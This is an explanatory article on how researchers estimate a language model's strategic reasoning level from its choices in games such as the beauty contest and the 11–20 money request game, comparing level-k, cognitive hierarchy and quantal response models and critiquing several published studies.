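# Estimating a language model's strategic level from its game choices

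## Games, levels and what counts as a model's choice

A player's strategic level is the number of steps of "I think that they think" reasoning that researchers assign to it based on its choices in a game. Behavioural economists developed the idea in the 1990s, after finding that people who play a game for the first time often depart from the predictions of standard game theory in regular ways. Since 2024, researchers have also assigned levels to large language models. They describe a game in a prompt, collect the answers, and fit the economists' models of human players to them. It is less clear what the fitted level measures when the player is a language model. That depends on details of the games, the economists' models, and how a language model comes to give an answer.

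The standard prediction for a game is an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a survey of the field, *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012) point out that equilibrium requires each player to choose the strategy with the highest expected payoff given their beliefs about the others, and requires those beliefs to be correct. People can learn correct beliefs if they play similar games often enough. When they first encounter a game, they can reach correct beliefs only by reasoning, and economists use levels to model play in these first encounters.

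### The beauty contest

In the beauty contest game, each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins a fixed prize. The name comes from John Maynard Keynes, who in 1936 compared the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will find prettiest.

In equilibrium, everyone guesses 0. The average cannot exceed 100, so a guess above 66.7 makes no sense. If nobody guesses above 66.7, a guess above 44.4 makes no sense either, and repeating the argument leaves only 0.

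People do not get there. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran the two-thirds game with 67 players in four sessions, and their first guesses averaged 36.7. Nobody chose 0. Nagel's explanation was that players reason upwards from a naive starting point instead of striking out bad guesses from the top. The starting point is the level-0 anchor, the choice assumed for a player who does not think about others. Here it is 50, the average of random guesses and also a number that stands out. A level-1 player takes everyone else to be at the anchor and makes a best response, the choice with the highest expected payoff given that belief: two-thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player expects 33.3 from the others and guesses 22.2. Level 3 gives 14.8, level 4 gives 9.9, and in general level k gives 50 × (2/3)^k, which approaches 0 without reaching it. (Strictly, a player's own guess pulls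 the average down a little. In a group of 16 the exact reply to an average of 50 among the others is 32.6. Nagel saw no sign that anyone computed this.)

The guesses clustered near the numbers that the levels predict. Almost half fell in the ranges Nagel assigned to level 1 (30 to 37) and level 2 (20 to 25), and few fell between the two ranges. Only 6 to 10 percent of guesses, depending on the version of the game, were at level 3 or higher.

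Two further results matter to anyone who treats a level as a score. The winning number in the first round was about 25, close to the level-2 guess, so a player who had reasoned all the way to 0 would have lost to one who stopped at 22. When the same groups played four rounds, learning the average after each, the median guess in each session fell from around 30 to 10 or less, but Nagel found no general increase in depth of reasoning. The most common guess was still two steps of reasoning from the previous round's average, so guesses fell as that average fell.

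### The 11–20 money request game

In the beauty contest, a player can choose a low number without reasoning step by step about the other players, for instance by knowing the equilibrium. In *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, Arad and Rubinstein (2012) tried to design a game with as few alternatives to that reasoning as possible. Each of two players asks for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receives that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other receives 20 more shekels.

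The natural anchor is 20, the largest sum and one that carries no risk. Against a player who asks for 20, asking for 19 pays 39 shekels, so 19 is level 1. By the same reasoning, 18 is level 2 and 17 is level 3. These levels depend less on exact assumptions than those in the beauty contest. The best response to a player who picks at random is also 19, so level 1 does not depend on the exact anchor, and 18 is the best choice for a player who believes that slightly more than half of the others will ask for 19. The best response to 11 is 20, so the best responses form a cycle and no pair of fixed requests is an equilibrium. In the only symmetric equilibrium, both players randomise.

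Arad and Rubinstein gave the game to 108 economics undergraduates in Tel Aviv who had not studied game theory:

| Request | Level, counting down from 20 | Equilibrium (%) | Students (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 19 | 1 | 10 | 12 |
| 18 | 2 | 15 | 30 |
| 17 | 3 | 20 | 32 |
| 16 | 4 | 25 | 6 |
| 15 | 5 | 25 | 1 |
| 11–14 | 6–9 | 0 | 13 |

Seventy-four percent of the students asked for 17, 18 or 19. After they chose, the researchers asked them, without warning, to explain their choice in writing. Almost all who chose 18 or 19 described the steps of reasoning that the level implies, as did 77 percent of those who chose 17. Students who asked for 11 to 16 often called their request a guess, and only one of them described four steps of reasoning. The second column of the table assigns a level to every request because a level can always be calculated, but in the lower rows it has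 almost nothing to do with how the students reasoned.

Lindner and Sutter, in *Level-k reasoning and time pressure in the 11-20 money request game*, also found shallow reasoning, and repeating the game hardly changed this. Under time pressure, however, their players came closer to equilibrium, "perhaps coincidentally". In equilibrium, players request 15 or 16 half the time, and these requests count as levels 5 and 4. A shift toward equilibrium would therefore look like deeper reasoning, even though the players had less time to reason.

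### The economists' models

The levels in both games come from the level-k model, in which a level-k player best-responds to the belief that all others are exactly one level lower. The model comes from Nagel's paper and two by Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson. In *Experimental evidence on players' models of other players* (1994), they studied games with a small table of payoffs and, by Nagel's account, found that people reasoned one or two steps deep or played the equilibrium. In *On Players' Models of Other Players* (1995), they sorted players into types that differ in what they assume about others and in how well they find the best choice given that assumption, two differences that a single number for a player's level does not separate.

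Level-k assumes that a level-3 player believes everyone else is at level 2, which is odd for someone who can reason that far. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) proposes instead that each player best-responds to a mixture of all lower levels, in their actual relative proportions. These come from a Poisson distribution, whose single parameter, τ (tau), is the mean number of reasoning steps. With τ at 1.5, a two-step player in the beauty contest believes that 40 percent of the others are at step 0, guessing 50 on average, and 60 percent are at step 1, guessing 33.3. The player therefore expects an average of 40 and guesses 26.7, whereas a level-2 player in level-k guesses 22.2. A three-step player guesses 23.9, and the guess never falls below about 22.3, however many steps are added. A guess just above 22 therefore indicates level 2 under level-k but very many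 steps under the cognitive hierarchy model.

Both models need to allow for error, because real choices vary. A common method is quantal response, in which better choices are more likely but not certain. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, give the usual formula, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(λu). Here u is the action's expected payoff and λ, the precision, sets how sharply choice probabilities respond to payoffs. At λ = 0 the player chooses at random, and as λ grows the player approaches a best response. Suppose a player in the 11–20 game is sure that the other will ask for 20. Asking for 19 pays 39 and asking for 20 pays 20, so at λ = 0.1 the player is 6.7 times as likely to ask for 19 as for 20. Expressing the payoffs in a smaller unit of currency without adjusting λ would change that ratio,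 so λ is hard to compare across games.

In *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) defined an equilibrium in which every player responds noisily and correctly expects the noise in the others' responses. Camerer and colleagues observe that the cognitive hierarchy model instead gives up correct beliefs and keeps exact best responses for players above step 0.

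Comparisons between language models and "the human level" rely on estimates of τ that are less settled than the comparisons imply. Camerer and colleagues fitted τ to 24 sets of beauty contest data and got a mean of 1.61 and a median of 1.30. Their estimates included 0.1 for a group at Pasadena City College, 1.1 for Nagel's German students and 3.7 for game theorists. From these and other games, they recommended 1.5 as a general value. Arad and Rubinstein obtained 2.36 from the 11–20 game. Wright and Leyton-Brown pooled ten sets of data on two-player games and put τ between 0.51 and 0.59, about a third of the recommended value. A language model with a τ of 1.2 is therefore above or below people depending on the people, game and data used for the comparison.

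### How a language model comes to choose

A language model's "choice" is the number that a researcher finds in the model's finished text. Unlike a student's single decision to write 33 on a card, that text comes from a series of random draws. The model produces it one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each position the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, the scores become probabilities, and the software draws one token at random according to them and adds it to the text. Rewording the prompt can change the scores, and with them the distribution of answers, even if every payoff stays the same.

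The researcher sets the temperature, which controls how random the draws are. The probability of a token with score z is proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. For example, at T = 1 a model might answer the beauty contest with 33 in 60 percent of cases, 22 in 30 percent and 0 in 10 percent. If each answer is a single token, the shares at T = 0.5 become 78, 20 and 2 percent. Near T = 0 the answer is 33 every time. Some researchers also use a setting called top-p, which limits the draw to the most likely tokens that together reach a given probability. With top-p at 0.9, the model in this example would never answer 0.

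The temperature formula has the same form as the quantal response formula, with 1/T in place of λ and scores in place of payoffs. But a score reflects how strongly the trained model favours a token as a continuation of the text, so a number with a higher payoff does not necessarily get a higher score. Lowering the temperature makes the model give its favoured answer more often, even if that answer is poor.

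Many current systems write a chain of thought before they answer, so the final number depends on that text as well as on the prompt. Once the chain contains a prediction that the others will probably say 33, for example, the answer 22 may be nearly certain. Most of the randomness is then in which chain the model writes. The overall probability of an answer is the average of its probability after each possible chain, weighted by how likely the model is to write that chain.

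Researchers can also set the depth of a model's reasoning themselves. In *K-Level Reasoning*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 predict the other players' moves and then respond to its own predictions, repeating the cycle to a set depth, at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9. (Their level 1 is a player who does not anticipate others, which economists call level 0.) Kader and Lee (2025), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, instead estimated depth from the models' answers. They gave the beauty contest, the 11–20 game and a third guessing game to six models, all since superseded, three of which were trained to reason at length before answering. Their standard temperature was 0.5, and they report that using 0.25 or 0.75 made little difference to the levels they found.

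Kader and Lee collected 100 answers per model, each to a fresh prompt, and call this "akin to" an experiment with 100 subjects. The arithmetic of fitting is the same, but the answers are repeated draws from one system rather than choices by 100 players. If 30 of Nagel's players guess near 22, a laboratory could retest those 30 people, whereas 30 such answers from a model come from the same system that gave the other 70. Drawing a thousand more answers would estimate the same distribution more precisely but would not add a player.

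A level fitted to a language model can be read in three ways. Camerer and colleagues give two possible reasons why people do not guess 0, without deciding between them: some players cannot reason as far as the equilibrium, or they doubt that others will. The fitted level could therefore be the player's depth of reasoning, meaning the number of steps it worked through before choosing. It could also reflect the player's belief about its opponents, in which case it is the number of steps the player expects from them, plus one for its own response. Or the level could be just a summary of how often each choice occurs, with no implication about the process behind it. This third reading starts from Arad and Rubinstein's warning that researchers may attribute a choice to a level when it came from a quite different rule.

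## The view that choices reveal a depth of reasoning

*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) treats a player's level as a measure of "the depth of iterated reasoning about others". It adds that researchers can infer the level from an action only if different levels choose different actions. On this view, a level is a property of the model, much like a score on an arithmetic test. The best argument for measuring it is that simpler ways of grading a player give wrong results.

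Payoffs are a poor measure of a player's depth of reasoning because they also depend on the opponent. *CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two players each choose A or B. If both choose A, each loses 8. If both choose B, each gains 1. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gains 5 and the other gets nothing. In the symmetric equilibrium, each player chooses A a third of the time. Suppose one player tosses a coin while the other works out this equilibrium and plays it. The coin-tosser earns 0.67 on average and the other player loses 0.17. If the second player instead anticipates the coin toss and makes the best response, which is always B, the coin-tosser averages 3 and the second player 0.5. The coin-tosser earns more in both cases without reasoning about the game at all. Language models' payoffs also vary with the opponent. Across the same 15 games,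 GPT-4o averaged 1.78 points a round against Llama 3.1 and 2.70 against Qwen-max.

Checking for equilibrium play has a different fault, because a player can only pass or fail. In the beauty contest, guesses of 22 and 80 both fail, although 22 was close to the winning number in Nagel's first rounds and 80 can never be a sensible guess. In *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025) also call such tests circular, because the tests assume perfect rationality to assess rationality. That charge is too strong, since one can measure a player's distance from a standard without assuming that anyone meets it. Fitting a level is an attempt to measure that distance, which a pass-or-fail test does not do.

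Inferring depth of reasoning from choices has a good record with people. Wright and Leyton-Brown fitted five behavioural models to part of their data and scored them on the rest. Quantal level-k, which combines levels with quantal response, predicted best, and equilibrium did worse than the behavioural models. In *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) collected 93,460 choices in 2,416 two-by-two games. They scored each theory on a scale from 0 percent, for random prediction, to 100 percent, for a neural network trained on the same choices. Equilibrium scored 24 percent, while a model of noisy, risk-averse level-1 players scored 82 percent.

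These results show that levels help predict choices, but not that people differ in depth of reasoning. When Zhu and colleagues fixed everyone at level 2 and let only the noise vary from game to game, the score rose to 96 percent. Letting the level vary as well added one percentage point.

### Sorting 100 answers into levels

Kader and Lee tested one standard model and one reasoning model from each of three companies: GPT-4 and o1-preview from OpenAI; Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 in its thinking mode from Anthropic; and Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking from Google. Their standard beauty contest had 11 players and a target of two-thirds of the average. In other versions, they changed the fraction to one-half or four-thirds, cut the group to two players, left its size unstated, or replaced the average with the median. They prompted each model to act as a human decision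 maker and described the other players as human too.

Before collecting guesses, the researchers asked each model, 25 times per question, about the rules and the best reply to a given list of other players' numbers. All six models answered correctly for the beauty contest. This result supports the view that choices reveal depth of reasoning. A model that can reply to known numbers but still guesses 33 can take a single step of reasoning, so its failure to go lower must have another cause. An obvious candidate is that it stops reasoning early.

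The level-k estimator starts with six types of player. Levels 1 to 4 predict the usual guesses, from 33.3 down to 9.9, and an equilibrium type predicts 0. A level-0 player picks any whole number from 0 to 100 with probability 1/101. Every type except level 0 makes errors, which follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution around its prediction. If f_k is the share of type k and h_k(y) is the probability that type k guesses y, the log-likelihood of the answers y_1 to y_100 is

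ln L = Σ_i ln [ Σ_k f_k · h_k(y_i) ].

The inner sum is the probability of one answer, whichever type produced it. The outer sum adds the logarithms of these probabilities over all answers. A computer then searches for the shares and the size of error that maximize the total. The result is a distribution over levels, such as 60 percent level 2 and 40 percent level 0.

Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 2 and all six types are equally common. A guess of 22 has a probability of about 0.20 under level 2, 0.01 under level 0 and almost zero under the others, so it is 95 percent likely to come from level 2. A guess of 28, which lies between the level 1 and level 2 predictions, has a probability of 0.006 under level 1, 0.003 under level 2 and 0.010 under level 0, so level 0 is the most likely source. The estimator therefore assigns guesses to level 0 when no other type predicts them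 well. A model that reasoned two steps from an anchor of 63 would also guess 28, and the estimator would probably classify it as a player who does not reason about other players.

The cognitive hierarchy estimator uses the same likelihood but replaces the free shares with one parameter, τ, which determines both the share of players at each step and the guess those players make.

### One guess under two models

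The guess at step k is

s_k = p × Σ_{j<k} f_k(j) · s_j,

where p is the target fraction and f_k(j) is the share of step-j players among all those below step k. The formula printed in Kader and Lee omits p, though their explanation of it includes the multiplication. Without p, step 1 would guess 50, the same as the anchor, and so would every later step.

When τ is 1.5, the relative numbers of players at steps 0 to 3 are 1, 1.5, 1.125 and 0.5625. A step-3 player therefore expects an average of (50 + 1.5 × 33.3 + 1.125 × 26.7) / 3.625, or 35.9, and guesses two-thirds of that, 23.9. A step-4 player also counts the step-3 players, so expects an average of 34.3 and guesses 22.8. The table compares these guesses with those of level-k and with the guesses for a τ of 2.2.

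| Level or step | Level-k | Cognitive hierarchy, τ = 1.5 | Cognitive hierarchy, τ = 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 | 25.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 | 22.0 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| 5 | 6.6 | 22.5 | 19.5 |

A language model that guesses 22 is at level 2 under level-k, but its step in the cognitive hierarchy depends on τ. With τ at 1.5, its guess best fits the deepest steps, although fewer than 7 percent of players in that hierarchy are at step 4 or beyond. With τ at 2.2, it is at step 3. As τ grows very large, players at step 2 expect almost everyone else to be at step 1, so their guess approaches 22.2 and the model is at step 2.

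The way τ is estimated is awkward for the depth view. The estimator fits τ to all 100 answers together, so the number of steps it assigns to one answer depends on the other 99, even though each came from a fresh prompt. If depth is a fact about how the model produced that answer, the other answers should not affect it.

### Reasoning models against standard models

Kader and Lee also used a guessing game for two players, which Miguel Costa-Gomes and Vincent Crawford designed in 2006. Each player has a range of permitted guesses and a multiplier, and earns more the closer the guess is to the multiplier times the other player's guess. Suppose one player has a range of 100 to 900 and a multiplier of 0.5, and the opponent has a range of 100 to 500 and a multiplier of 1.5. The first player guesses 150 at level 1, 250 at level 2 and 112.5 at level 3. A model therefore cannot appear to reason deeply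 just by naming a low number. Each of the 100 runs covered 16 such games, so Kader and Lee could fit a level to each run. The results exclude GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash because both models got almost all the best-reply questions for this game wrong.

The table gives selected estimates of τ from Kader and Lee, with 95 percent intervals:

| Player | Beauty contest, standard | Two players | Target 4/3 of average | Guessing game | 11–20 game |
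|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.39 (2.23–2.46) | 0.87 (0.79–0.94) | 0.00 (0.00–0.00) | – | 0.91 (0.86–0.97) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 (2.87–2.87) | 1.17 (1.12–1.24) | 0.00 (0.00–0.00) | 0.69 (0.00–1.43) | 0.00 (0.00–0.00) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 (0.79–0.91) | 0.00 (0.00–0.00) | 0.00 (0.00–0.00) | – | 0.00 (0.00–0.00) |
| o1-preview | 4.42 (4.00–4.77) | 7.09 (6.42–8.00) | 0.95 (0.74–0.96) | 2.84 (1.78–4.08) | 1.21 (1.11–1.31) |
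| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 4.00 (0.00–4.23) | 2.33 (2.24–2.42) | 0.00 (0.00–0.00) | 1.94 (1.29–2.91) | 0.00 (0.00–0.70) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2.46 (2.39–2.72) | 1.86 (1.79–1.91) | 0.00 (0.00–0.00) | 1.51 (0.68–2.51) | 1.00 (1.00–1.22) |
| People | 0.00 (0.00–1.09) | 0.00 (0.00–0.00) | 0.36 (0.00–0.57) | 1.78 (0.81–3.00) | 3.14 (2.17–3.65) |

In the standard beauty contest, each company's reasoning model scores 1.1 to 2.0 steps above its standard model. Kader and Lee attribute the gap to training that rewards working through problems step by step. They expect it to be temporary, because later standard models probably learned from the output of reasoning models. The guessing game is better evidence for depth, because there are fewer published discussions of it that a model could have learned from. In that game, o1-preview reached 2.84 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 0.69, and their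 intervals do not overlap.

The highest estimate in the table, a τ of 7.09 for o1-preview, is much weaker evidence. With two players, two-thirds of the average is always closer to the lower number, so the lower guess wins and a guess of 0 can never lose. A player who notices this does not need to reason about the opponent at all, let alone for seven steps. o1-preview probably scored so high because it noticed this.

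The human figures are also odd. A τ of 0.00 in the standard beauty contest would put all of Nagel's players at step 0, whereas Camerer and colleagues had estimated 1.1. The estimate probably fell to zero because human guesses are widely scattered, and a type that guesses at random can fit scattered data more easily than a Poisson hierarchy can. In the 11–20 game, the estimate is higher than the earlier one, at 3.14 compared with Arad and Rubinstein's 2.36. The claim that reasoning models often exceed people therefore depends partly on the estimator.

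The fitted τ is sometimes unstable. Kader and Lee computed intervals for it by repeatedly resampling the 100 answers and fitting τ again. For Claude Sonnet 4 the interval runs from 0.00 to 4.23, so the estimate can be about four steps of reasoning or none, depending on the resample. In the 11–20 game, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking was at least comparable with people under the level-k fit, but its τ under the cognitive hierarchy was only 1.00. The cognitive hierarchy uses a Poisson distribution, which has a single peak and so could not match the several separate peaks in the model's requests.

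When the target is four-thirds of the average, the same reasoning raises the guess from 50 to 66.7, 88.9 and finally 100. Every model except o1-preview dropped to zero. Kader and Lee suspect that the models had mostly learned from versions in which the numbers go down. If so, some of the apparent depth of reasoning in the standard version comes from familiarity with it.

Kader and Lee also had 11 copies of a model play each other for ten rounds, learning the average after each round. When the target was two-thirds of the average, all six models moved towards 0, and the reasoning models moved faster. Kader and Lee describe this as reaching higher orders of reasoning. Nagel's simpler explanation for people, that they apply a constant depth of reasoning to a falling average, might also fit the models. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require measuring each guess from the previous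 round's average instead of from 50.

### Weights and error rates in matrix games

Liu and colleagues estimate levels from games in which each player has only two or three actions. They used four classic games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and 11 randomly generated ones. Six models played each other for 30 rounds per game: DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen-max, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers prompted the models to return a number and no explanation. In the basic condition, the models did not see what had happened in earlier rounds.

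A level-0 player in their level-k model picks every action with equal probability. A level-k player makes the best response to level k−1 with probability 1 − ε_k, and with probability ε_k, the error rate, picks one of the other actions. With three actions, one best response and an error rate of 0.1, the probabilities are 90, 5 and 5 percent. Each level also has a weight α_k, and the predicted probability of an action is the weighted sum

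s(a) = Σ_k α_k · s_k(a).

Liu and colleagues choose the weights and error rates that make the observed actions most likely. They start the search from ten random points and keep the best result. The model's score is the mean level, Σ k·α_k. They also fit a Poisson version, in which players above level 0 respond without error to the mixture of lower levels and one parameter sets all the weights. (They call this parameter λ, but it is the mean of the Poisson distribution, which corresponds to τ, and has nothing to do with precision.)

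Both versions allow four levels, from 0 to 3, so no model can score above 3. Studies of people justify such caps by what people can plausibly compute. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026) fits a level to each person from both choices and stated beliefs. It includes only levels 1 and 2, partly because higher levels would demand too much calculation in a game with ten strategies. That reason does not easily apply to a language model. Liu and colleagues instead justify their cap by fit, since adding a fourth level improved the likelihood for some models and adding a fifth hardly improved it.

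The cap on levels still affects the score. In the Poisson version, GPT-4o's mean level is 0.64 with three levels allowed, 1.25 with four and 1.90 with five, so Liu and colleagues warn against comparing means across caps. Because the researchers chose the length of the scale, a mean level of 1.25 cannot be read as one and a quarter steps of reasoning.

With four levels, the mean levels were:

| Model | Level-k: basic | With chat | With memory | Poisson: basic | With chat | With memory |
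|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 1.46 | 0.71 | 1.05 | 1.14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.05 | 0.57 | 1.09 | 1.22 | 0.46 | 1.31 |
| GPT-4o | 1.10 | 0.60 | 1.18 | 1.25 | 0.69 | 1.32 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.74 | 0.30 | 1.03 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 1.15 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.13 | 0.54 | 1.54 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 1.07 |
| Qwen-max | 0.68 | 0.27 | 1.15 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 1.23 |

Llama 3.1 has the highest basic score under level-k but is well behind GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro in the Poisson version. Memory has a more consistent effect. When the prompt listed the actions and payoffs of all earlier rounds, every model's mean level rose in both versions. But with that history, a model can choose a good reply to its opponent's usual play in one step, without working out the opponent's reasoning. If the opponent behaves like a level-1 player, that reply is scored as level 2.

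In the chat condition, each player first had a short conversation with an adviser, another copy of the same model. Mean levels fell for five of the six models and rose for DeepSeek-V3. Liu and colleagues conclude that chat degrades strategic reasoning, possibly because cooperative models adopt their advisers' suggestions. But in their own results, when each model played against a copy of itself, chat raised the average payoff for all six, from 1.97 to 2.64 for DeepSeek-V3 and from 1.92 to 2.23 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

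If chat made the models more cooperative, we would expect their levels to drop and their payoffs to rise. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate both do better than two who defect, yet cooperating is never a best response. The estimator can treat cooperation only as random choice or error, so a model that cooperates after careful thought gets a lower level than one that defects without thinking.

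The effect of chat also depends on the cap on levels. Under level-k, chat lowers the estimate for Qwen-max from 0.68 to 0.27 with four levels, but raises it from 0.73 to 1.14 with five.

### Precision that rises with level

Jia and colleagues use truncated quantal response, a model that combines the Poisson hierarchy with noisy choice. A player's precision, λ_k = γk, is proportional to the player's level k. A level-0 player has zero precision and chooses at random, while a level-2 player responds twice as sharply to payoffs as a level-1 player. γ is meant to capture how hard the game is, so that τ can describe the player's reasoning alone.

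To get the likelihood of a set of choices, they compute each action's expected payoff at every level, given how the lower levels play, and turn the payoffs into probabilities with the quantal response formula. They then average these probabilities over levels with Poisson weights. Their printed formula for the expected payoff multiplies the lower levels' probabilities together, whereas a mixture would average them. For each game they choose the τ and γ that make the observed choices most likely, although one game's frequencies probably cannot separate the two. They ran each game 30 times per model, at a temperature of 1.

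The prisoner's dilemma shows the effect of tying precision to level. In the basic version, each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Against a random opponent, defecting yields 1.5 more on average than cooperating. With γ at 1, a level-1 player defects 82 percent of the time. For a level-2 player who faces a mixture of 40 percent level 0 and 60 percent level 1, defecting yields only 1.3 more, because this opponent cooperates less often. But the precision has doubled, so the player defects 93 percent of the time. If the precision had stayed at 1, the player would have defected 79 percent of the time, slightly less than at level 1.

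So the extra step of reasoning contributes nothing to the rise in defection, because defecting is the better choice whatever the other player does. In this game, τ mainly reflects how reliably a language model defects. Because every level in the fitted model defects at least half the time, a player who always cooperates gets about the same τ as one who tosses a coin. Jia and colleagues estimated o1-preview's τ at 0.14 in this game and 4.74 in a zero-sum game. The lower figure could come from either random choice or steady cooperation.

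They tested 22 models on 13 games, including zero-sum games, games with hidden information, and versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt (in which both players gain most by cooperating, but a player who cooperates alone gets nothing). Counting ties, o3-mini had the highest τ in seven games, o1-preview in six and DeepSeek-R1 in five. The paper lists only four for o1-preview because it leaves out that model's ties. Larger models did not always score higher. In the basic prisoner's dilemma, Granite 3.1 MoE, with 3 billion parameters, had the highest τ at 3.90, while Llama 3.1 405B got 1.37.

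Jia and colleagues compared models with people on a single game from Stahl and Wilson's 1994 experiment, with three actions per player. Seventeen of the models and prompting set-ups scored above the human players. Jia and colleagues call the result a snapshot, but it deserves even less weight than that word suggests, because under level-k, players at levels 1 and 3 choose the same action in this game.

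If τ measures depth of reasoning, letting a model reason step by step should raise it. In their basic prompt, Jia and colleagues told models not to explain their thinking. For 13 models, they replaced that instruction with a request to explain the reasoning step by step. Claude 3 Opus's τ rose from 1.13 to 4.26 in the basic zero-sum game and fell from 3.39 to 0.27 in the basic stag hunt. GPT-4o's fell from 1.54 to 0.51 in the zero-sum game and rose from 1.97 to 4.23 in one with hidden information. The researchers conclude that step-by-step prompting helps where τ starts low and can distract models where τ is already high.

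Noise alone could produce that pattern. If 30 runs give an imprecise estimate, unusually low estimates will tend to rise on a repeat and unusually high ones to fall, even with the same prompt. The tables give no uncertainty intervals for τ, so readers cannot tell how much of the change is noise. Repeating the basic condition would have shown how much the estimate varies under the same prompt.

Jia and colleagues also had the models choose as people of a given age, sex, religion, politics and other traits, and regressed τ on these traits. GPT-4o's τ was 0.27 higher for female personas than for male ones, and they interpret this and similar effects as signs of bias. Such effects would count against depth as a fixed capacity, since telling a model the player's sex doesn't change the game. But the regressions for the 22 models contain 484 coefficients, of which about 30 are significant at the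 5 percent level, and about 24 would be significant by chance alone.

All the models in these three studies are now old. The most recent, Claude Sonnet 4, dates from May 2025, and GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 are older. The rankings therefore do not show how current models compare.

### Depth or a learned answer

The gap between reasoning and standard models has since appeared in very different games. Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, fitted a quantal level-k model to choices in all 144 two-by-two games that differ in how the players rank the four outcomes. Three models without a separate reasoning stage (two versions of Qwen2.5 and one of Llama 3.1) came out near level 1, as did people. GPT-OSS, a reasoning model from OpenAI, came out at 2.07. With so many games, a memorised answer to one famous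 puzzle cannot explain the difference. Ferraz and colleagues warn that the fit shows only that GPT-OSS's choices resemble those of a higher-level player, not that the model reasons more deeply internally or that its written reasoning caused the choices.

A model's level could be stable without showing how deeply the model reasons. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran six sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, through the beauty contest and a repeated game about contributing to a shared pot. Teo concludes that a model's size determines its level and that the level stays the same throughout a game. Teo suggests that the model recognises the kind of game and retrieves a way of playing it, without working through the steps. The collapse of Kader and Lee's models when the target rose to four-thirds of the average fits this account well.

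Evidence from inside a model could help decide between the two. A level-1 player needs to know only its own payoffs, but a level-2 player must also work out which action the opponent's payoffs favour. Ferraz and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' last-layer activations to identify the action that each player's payoffs favoured. In all four models, the classifiers succeeded for the model's own payoffs but did no better than chance for the opponent's.

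The depth view predicts this for the three models near level 1, but not for GPT-OSS. However, the researchers recorded GPT-OSS only after it had finished reasoning, when it may no longer have needed the opponent's payoffs. The two versions of Qwen2.5 are harder to reconcile with the view. The base model and the version trained further to follow instructions chose almost identically. But after the researchers accounted for the payoffs themselves, the internal signal for the model's own payoffs helped predict the choice only in the instruction-trained version.

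## The view that a level records what the model expects of its opponent

A beauty contest player who could reason all the way down to 0 should still guess about 33 if they expect the others to guess around 50. A guess of 33 therefore doesn't necessarily show that the player could reason no further. On this view, a fitted level measures the player's opponent model, meaning their assumptions about who the others are and how they will choose, and a low level can be a good reply to opponents who reason little.

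### Capacity and belief in people

Alaoui and Penta (2014), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, separate a player's capacity from the level the player acts on. Capacity, which they call the cognitive bound, is the largest number of steps the player can conceive of in a given game. Each further step takes effort, which reflects the player's ability, and has a value, which depends only on the payoffs. The player stops before the first step whose effort exceeds its value. If the first four steps take 1, 2, 4 and 7 units of effort and each has a value of 5, the player's capacity is 3. If the stakes rise so that each step has a value of 8, the player takes the fourth step too.

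The level played then depends on the opponent as well:

level played = min(capacity, level expected of the opponent + 1).

In the 11–20 game, a player with a capacity of 3 could ask for 17. If this player expects the opponent to ask for 19, the best request is 18, which an observer would score as level 2. The choice reveals the player's capacity only when the opponent seems to the player at least as sophisticated.

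*Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels* (Agranov, Potamites and colleagues, 2012) provides the cleanest evidence that people adjust in this way. Students played the two-thirds game in groups of eight against different opponents. Some faced seven computers that they knew would pick numbers at random. Anyone who can reason at least one step should then guess about 32, even if they could reason ten steps, and 49 percent of them guessed between 30 and 37.

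Another 54 students made eight guesses each in one sitting, with no feedback. They played against groups of seven opponents, which ranged from all computers to all economics graduate students trained in such games. The graduates had made their guesses earlier, playing among themselves. About 43 percent of the students lowered their guesses as graduates replaced computers. About 44 percent made guesses that went up and down with no clear pattern, and the rest mostly kept to the same number.

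| Opponents | Mean guess, all students | τ (90% interval) | Mean, those who adjusted | Mean, those with no pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 computers | 38.6 | 0.81 (0.57–1.42) | 34.3 | 46.4 |
| 4 computers, 3 graduates | 34.3 | 1.22 (0.73–1.56) | 26.8 | 43.6 |
| 7 graduates | 30.8 | 1.62 (1.00–2.25) | 16.2 | 45.4 |

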